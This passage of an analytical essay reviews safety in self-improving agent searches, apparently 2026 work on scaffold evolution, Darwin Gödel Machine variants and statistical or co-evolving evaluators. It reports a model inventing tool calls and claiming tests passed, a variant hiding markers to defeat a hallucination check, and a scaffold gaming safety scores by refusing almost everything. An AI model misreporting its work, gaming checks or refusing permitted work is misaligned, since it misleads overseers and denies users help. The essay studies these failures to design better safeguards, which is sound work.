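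Rosser and Foerster ran the search for 20 generations on each benchmark. From each run they chose the scaffold with the highest sum of capability and safety, leaving out any that had gamed the safety score. They also measured helpfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. The table compares each chosen scaffold with the best starting scaffold on each measure:

| Search | Capability | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
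| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | 78.0% → 62.0% | 40.8% → 86.0% | 87.2% → 83.6% |
| MMLU | 81.6% → 84.0% | 40.8% → 84.4% | 87.2% → 76.0% |
| GPQA | 32.4% → 36.8% | 40.8% → 49.2% | 87.2% → 86.8% |

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites a reported average safety gain of 79.4% as evidence that scaffold design is important for safety. This is a relative gain. The average share of safe answers rose 32 percentage points, from 40.8% to 73.2%.

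Two of the three safety gains are far too large to be due to chance. The third, 8 points on a test of 250 questions, could be due to chance. Rosser and Foerster also say that capability stayed the same or improved, but this is doubtful for the DROP run. The chosen scaffold scored 9 points below the safest starting scaffold on DROP and 16 points below the most capable one. Another scaffold from the same run scored 79.0% on DROP but gave safe answers only 46.4% of the time, so a developer would have had to choose between the two.

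It isn't clear how much of the gain came from selection. When Claude changed a scaffold, the program gave it a randomly chosen instruction, and 7 of the 25 possible instructions were about safety. One was to add an agent to oversee ethics. Edits that follow these instructions could make scaffolds safer even if parents were chosen at random. In terms of the Price equation, the experiment changed selection and transmission at once.

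In another experiment, Rosser and Foerster reversed the safety objective to reward unsafe answers. They left out the safety instructions but never told Claude to make anything unsafe. After ten generations on DROP, the most harmful scaffold gave unsafe answers 81.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the worst starting scaffold. Its DROP score of 67.7% was within the range of the starting scaffolds, so the capability benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

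They conclude that unsafe scaffolds are easier to find than safe ones, since the reversed search ran for half as many generations. I don't think the numbers support that. The 5-point increase is within the margin of error, while two of the safety searches more than doubled the share of safe answers. The reversed search had less room to make answers less safe, because most of the starting scaffolds already answered unsafely more than half the time. Oddly, its most capable scaffold gave unsafe answers 26% of the time, less often than any of the starting scaffolds.

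They also ran the search on capability alone. Compared with the best starting scaffold on each benchmark, the share of safe answers rose from 31% to 39% with DROP and from 18% to 58% with MMLU, but fell from 56% to 44% with GPQA. The workflow search described earlier lost most of its refusals when selection ignored safety, but safety did not fall consistently across these three runs.

The safety scores may not be very reliable. One starting scaffold, which assigns expert roles to its agents, gave safe answers 18% of the time in the first experiment. In the reversed experiment, the same unchanged scaffold gave unsafe answers 46% of the time, which implies that 54% were safe. The reported margins of error are about ±6 points, so chance in choosing the questions is unlikely to explain the difference. Developers should therefore be careful about comparing scores from different experiments.

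### Gaming the safety score

The safest scaffold in the GPQA run gave safe answers 95.2% of the time, partly because it replied "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" to questions outside its domain. Science questions were in its domain, so it scored about as well on GPQA as the starting scaffolds, but its helpfulness was only 49.6%.

Rosser and Foerster used the helpfulness score to detect this and excluded the scaffold from their final choice. But the search didn't use helpfulness to pick parents, so a scaffold like this could still have had descendants. One of the safety instructions may have encouraged the behavior, since it called for a default output whenever the system detected harmful patterns.

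A search can require usefulness from the start. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) lets a scaffold become a parent only if it still completes enough tasks, which rules out scaffolds that score well on safety by refusing nearly everything. It doesn't rule out scaffolds that refuse only requests found in neither the task benchmark nor the safety test.

When its context became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. It might report, for example, that six tests had passed when it had run none. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues ran the archive for 150 iterations to see whether it could stop this. Unlike refusing everything, which makes an agent safe but useless, removing the tool-use markers raised one variant's score without fixing the problem.

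Each variant was scored on three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for not inventing tool use. If it invented none, it could earn up to one more for using real tools every time it called the model. The final score was the average across the tasks, so the maximum was 2.0. To detect invented tool use, the system added special markers to the record whenever the agent really used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a record of tool use.

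One variant reached 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the agent's records of tool use, then tried several remedies, such as deleting a claimed result from the output when no tool had run. The variant that reached 2.0 had reformatted the records without the markers, so the model had none to imitate and the check found nothing. Zhang and colleagues call this "objective hacking", or optimizing the measure instead of solving the problem.

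Someone reading the code might easily have missed this. The edit replaced text markers with a tidier data format, and a code comment described it that way. It isn't clear that the model meant to cheat, but an archive would select for the edit either way.

Gaming was less common when the agents couldn't see the checking functions, but hiding them didn't stop this variant, because it only needed to change the records that the check relied on. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which the agent can edit only its own scaffold and a separate program scans the test runs for signs of gaming. In the hallucination experiment, the sandbox could similarly have kept its own record of every command that ran, so that the agent couldn't affect the evidence by changing its own logs.

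Three tasks is also a very small test. Zhang and colleagues argue that three are enough because a variant that invents tool use on one task will probably do so on the others. But a variant with a fault that appears at random in 30% of tasks would pass all three 34% of the time, so in a run of 150 iterations many faulty variants could pass by luck.

### An imperfect gate over many generations

In the ten-variant example, two variants start without the habit of asking. When asking lowers a variant's score, the variants without the habit are 1.25 times as successful as those with it, and the habit disappears if there is no gate.

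Now suppose that every variant must pass a safety test before it can become a parent, and that the test catches a share $g$ of the variants without the habit. Their relative success falls from $r$ to $r(1-g)$, so the earlier formula for the share without the habit becomes

$$q^* = \frac{u}{1-r(1-g)}$$

where $u$ is the 2% transmission loss and $r$ is 1.25.

| Share the gate catches | Long-run share without the habit |
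| --- | --- |
| 20% | 100% |
| 25% | 32% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 2.3% |
| 100% | 2.0% |

A gate that catches 90% of variants without the habit cuts their share from 20% to 5% in one generation and eventually to 2.3%. Even a perfect gate leaves 2%, because editing keeps producing these variants, though none of them reproduce. If the gate catches less than about 22%, they still take over, because their higher scores more than make up for the ones it stops.

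False alarms also matter if the gate is weak. Suppose it wrongly bars one in ten askers. If it catches 90% of the variants without the habit, the long-run share barely changes. If it catches only 25%, those variants take over, whereas without false alarms they settled at 32%.

The developer needs to test the final agent too. If each of 40 variants has a 2.3% chance of lacking the habit, there is about a 60% chance that at least one lacks it. Since those variants tend to score higher, a developer who deploys the top scorer is more likely to get one than a developer who picks at random.

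The calculation assumes that the gate has the same chance of catching every variant without the habit. It more likely catches some kinds and always misses others. For example, a variant might ask before deleting files only when the instructions look like those in the safety test. If one variant in 1,000 does this, has the same advantage of 1.25 and passes the behavior on to its offspring, such variants make up half the population after about 28 generations. The gate would still be working as designed, and about 2.3% of the other variants would still fail it.

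The undetected kind spreads faster the more that asking lowers an agent's score. If asking made no difference to the score, the undetected kind would still grow, because askers' offspring sometimes lose the habit, but its share would take about 340 generations to reach half. Developers therefore have a reason to reduce the score penalty for safe behavior as well as to test for it. In the earlier example of a benchmark where nobody answers an agent's questions, adding a simulated user who replies would remove much of the penalty for asking.

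Changing the test also helps. In the faster case, the undetected kind is only about 1% of the population after ten generations, so a new test that caught it then would remove it before it spread. *Evolution Under Fire* similarly evolves harder attacks against the best-performing scaffolds, then uses those attacks in the next stage of the search. This works only if the new attacks expose the weakness. A test that varies the wording of the instructions may still miss a variant that stops asking after its hundredth command.

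### The cost of a cautious rule

A stricter rule for saving updates rejects good changes as well as bad ones. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* measured this with agents that learn to trade in a simulated market and save what they learn in written skill documents. The researchers compared an open rule with a safeguarded one, which saved an update only if it improved results in validation tests and caused no serious regression. They then tested every proposed update on market episodes that neither rule had used.

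| | Open rule | Safeguarded rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Better updates missed | 0% | 16.5% |
| Accepted updates that helped on unseen episodes | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Agreement between validation and unseen episodes | 56.9% | 55.8% |

"Harmful" here means that an update lowered the trading score, not that it made the agent less safe. The safeguards halved the number of harmful updates, mostly by accepting fewer updates overall, and they also rejected many that would have helped. They did not make the validation tests any better at predicting results on unseen episodes, and agreement of about 56% is only a little better than a coin toss.

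That can still be worthwhile. On average, the safeguarded agents did better in unfamiliar markets and forgot less of what they had learned. But the same researchers found a problem when the agent proposed four candidates for each update instead of one. The best candidate was stronger, but the selected one fell further short of it, and results in unfamiliar markets got worse. An archive that tries many edits against a fixed safety test could have the same problem, because each additional variant is another chance for one to pass for the wrong reason.

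A safety gate depends on how well its test results match what the agent does in real use. If the match is weak, raising the pass mark sacrifices a lot of capability for little safety. A developer could estimate the match by running a second safety test, written by different people and never used for selection, on the variants that pass the first.

### Statistical Gödel Machines

The archive can also require better evidence before it accepts a change. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the proof that the original Gödel machine required with a statistical test, and limits the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement.

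Their system keeps one current version. When a proposed change looks promising, the system freezes it and compares it with the current version on fresh test data. It adopts the change only if the evidence passes a threshold fixed in advance. If the system tried 80 useless changes and allowed a 5% chance of error each time, it would have a 98% chance of accepting at least one. Wu and colleagues therefore divide a single error budget $\delta$ among all the tests. One option is to allow test number $k$ an error rate of

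$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

With a total budget of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The chance of at least one false acceptance can't exceed the sum of these shares, which is never more than 5%, however many tests there are.

The guarantee depends on what Wu and colleagues call a protected verification layer. The evaluator, the fresh data, the test code and the budget record must all be out of the agent's reach. Restarting the program must not reset the budget, or the system could keep trying until it passed by chance.

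A test of the method used 2,000 simulated runs of a program that estimates integrals and can change how finely it divides up each function. When the system accepted changes after only eight comparisons, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one change that wasn't an improvement. With the error budget, none did. However, the error budget raised the final success rate only from 75.8% to 77.7% and required about nine times as many evaluations. In a version with a stricter accuracy requirement, eight comparisons led to no mistakes, so the extra tests gained nothing.

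The error budget was not clearly worthwhile in these experiments. A simpler rule, with a 5% error rate for each test and no overall budget, also made no mistakes in the first version and cost less. In separate simulations with artificial data, the budget prevented some false acceptances, but nearly all were for changes that made no difference. It also rejected more of the useful changes, and final performance was lower.

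Applying this to an archive of coding agents would be expensive. I calculate from Wu and colleagues' sufficient condition that the first test would need about 2,000 comparisons to have an 80% chance of accepting a 10-point improvement. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's testing costs, they would cost about $12,000 for one variant, more than half the cost of the original run. A more efficient test would need fewer comparisons, but 60 tasks would probably still be far too few.

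A rule that accepts only improvements would also block paths to better agents that pass through worse ones. In the lineage of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent, a child twice scored below its parent, and this rule would probably have rejected both. A developer might instead apply the statistical test only to constraints such as safety, and accept any variant that isn't much less safe than its parent. But small permitted losses can add up. Wu and colleagues mention this problem in medical software, where researchers call it "bio-creep". If each edit may lower the refusal rate by one percentage point, 20 edits can lower it by 20 points without breaking the rule. Comparing each variant with the starting agent instead of its parent would prevent this.

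Wu and colleagues say that the method also can't repair a badly chosen objective, contaminated test data or an evaluator that has changed. If the objective is the number of GitHub issues solved, a variant that solves more of them because it never asks for permission is a real improvement by that measure, and the system will adopt it. The method also doesn't limit rare catastrophes, because it tests averages.

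### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

Statistical Gödel Machines assume a fixed objective, but a fixed test becomes less useful once agents have learned to beat it, and some work has no good test. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents. It is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, in which each species has to keep adapting because its competitors are evolving too.

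The archive contains agents that do the work and agents that judge it, such as writers and reviewers of scientific papers. The system divides the search into periods and uses a single frozen reviewer to score every paper within each period, so all the writers face the same standard. Meanwhile, new reviewers compete on a separate set of papers, which Iacob and colleagues call the anchor, whose real accept-or-reject decisions are known. At the end of the period, a new reviewer replaces the current one only if it does better on the replacement test.

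The system then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer and rescores older variants with the new reviewer as needed. This addresses a problem from the previous section, in which an archive kept choosing an unsafe program because the program's score predated the rule change. A developer who strengthened a safety test could use the same method to stop old passes from counting.

Iacob and colleagues also use past mistakes to improve the reviewers. Each time they replace a reviewer, they collect the machine-written papers it had accepted. Later reviewers earn credit for rejecting those papers as well as for matching human decisions on the anchor. The resulting reviewer was equally strict with machine-written and human-written papers. A safety version might collect actions that an old reviewer approved and that later proved harmful. Without the human decisions, though, this would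 reward a reviewer for rejecting everything, much like the scaffold that refused every question outside its domain.

With this method, the best agent passed 82.1% of unseen tasks on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, compared with 75.0% when the evaluator never changed. In paper writing, the acceptance rate from a separate panel of AI reviewers rose from 21.8% to 40.5%. These results measure the quality of code and papers, so they don't show whether an evolving reviewer would protect a constraint such as asking before deleting.

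The anchor limits how far a reviewer can drift, but only on judgments it covers. If none of its examples involve deleted files, a reviewer that ignores careless deletion can score as well as one that notices it. The writers have no anchor. Iacob and colleagues can compare writers only within a period, when they share a reviewer, and use outside judges to assess them afterwards. Writers can exploit a weakness in the current reviewer until it is replaced, and for longer if the new reviewer has the same weakness.

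Shared code makes that more likely. In the DeepSWE search, 83% of the accepted edits changed code that the programming agent and its reviewer both used. Iacob and colleagues see this as an advantage, because one edit can improve both. But if an edit removed a shared prompt's warning about deleting files, the programming agent could become more careless and the reviewer less likely to object. A developer could reduce this risk by keeping the safety reviewer's code separate, but would lose some of those shared improvements.

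A laboratory could fairly easily build an anchor for a habit like asking before deleting. People could read a few thousand records of agents at work and mark each deletion that needed permission. Building an anchor for a security hole that nobody has discovered yet would be much harder, because the people labeling the examples would miss it.
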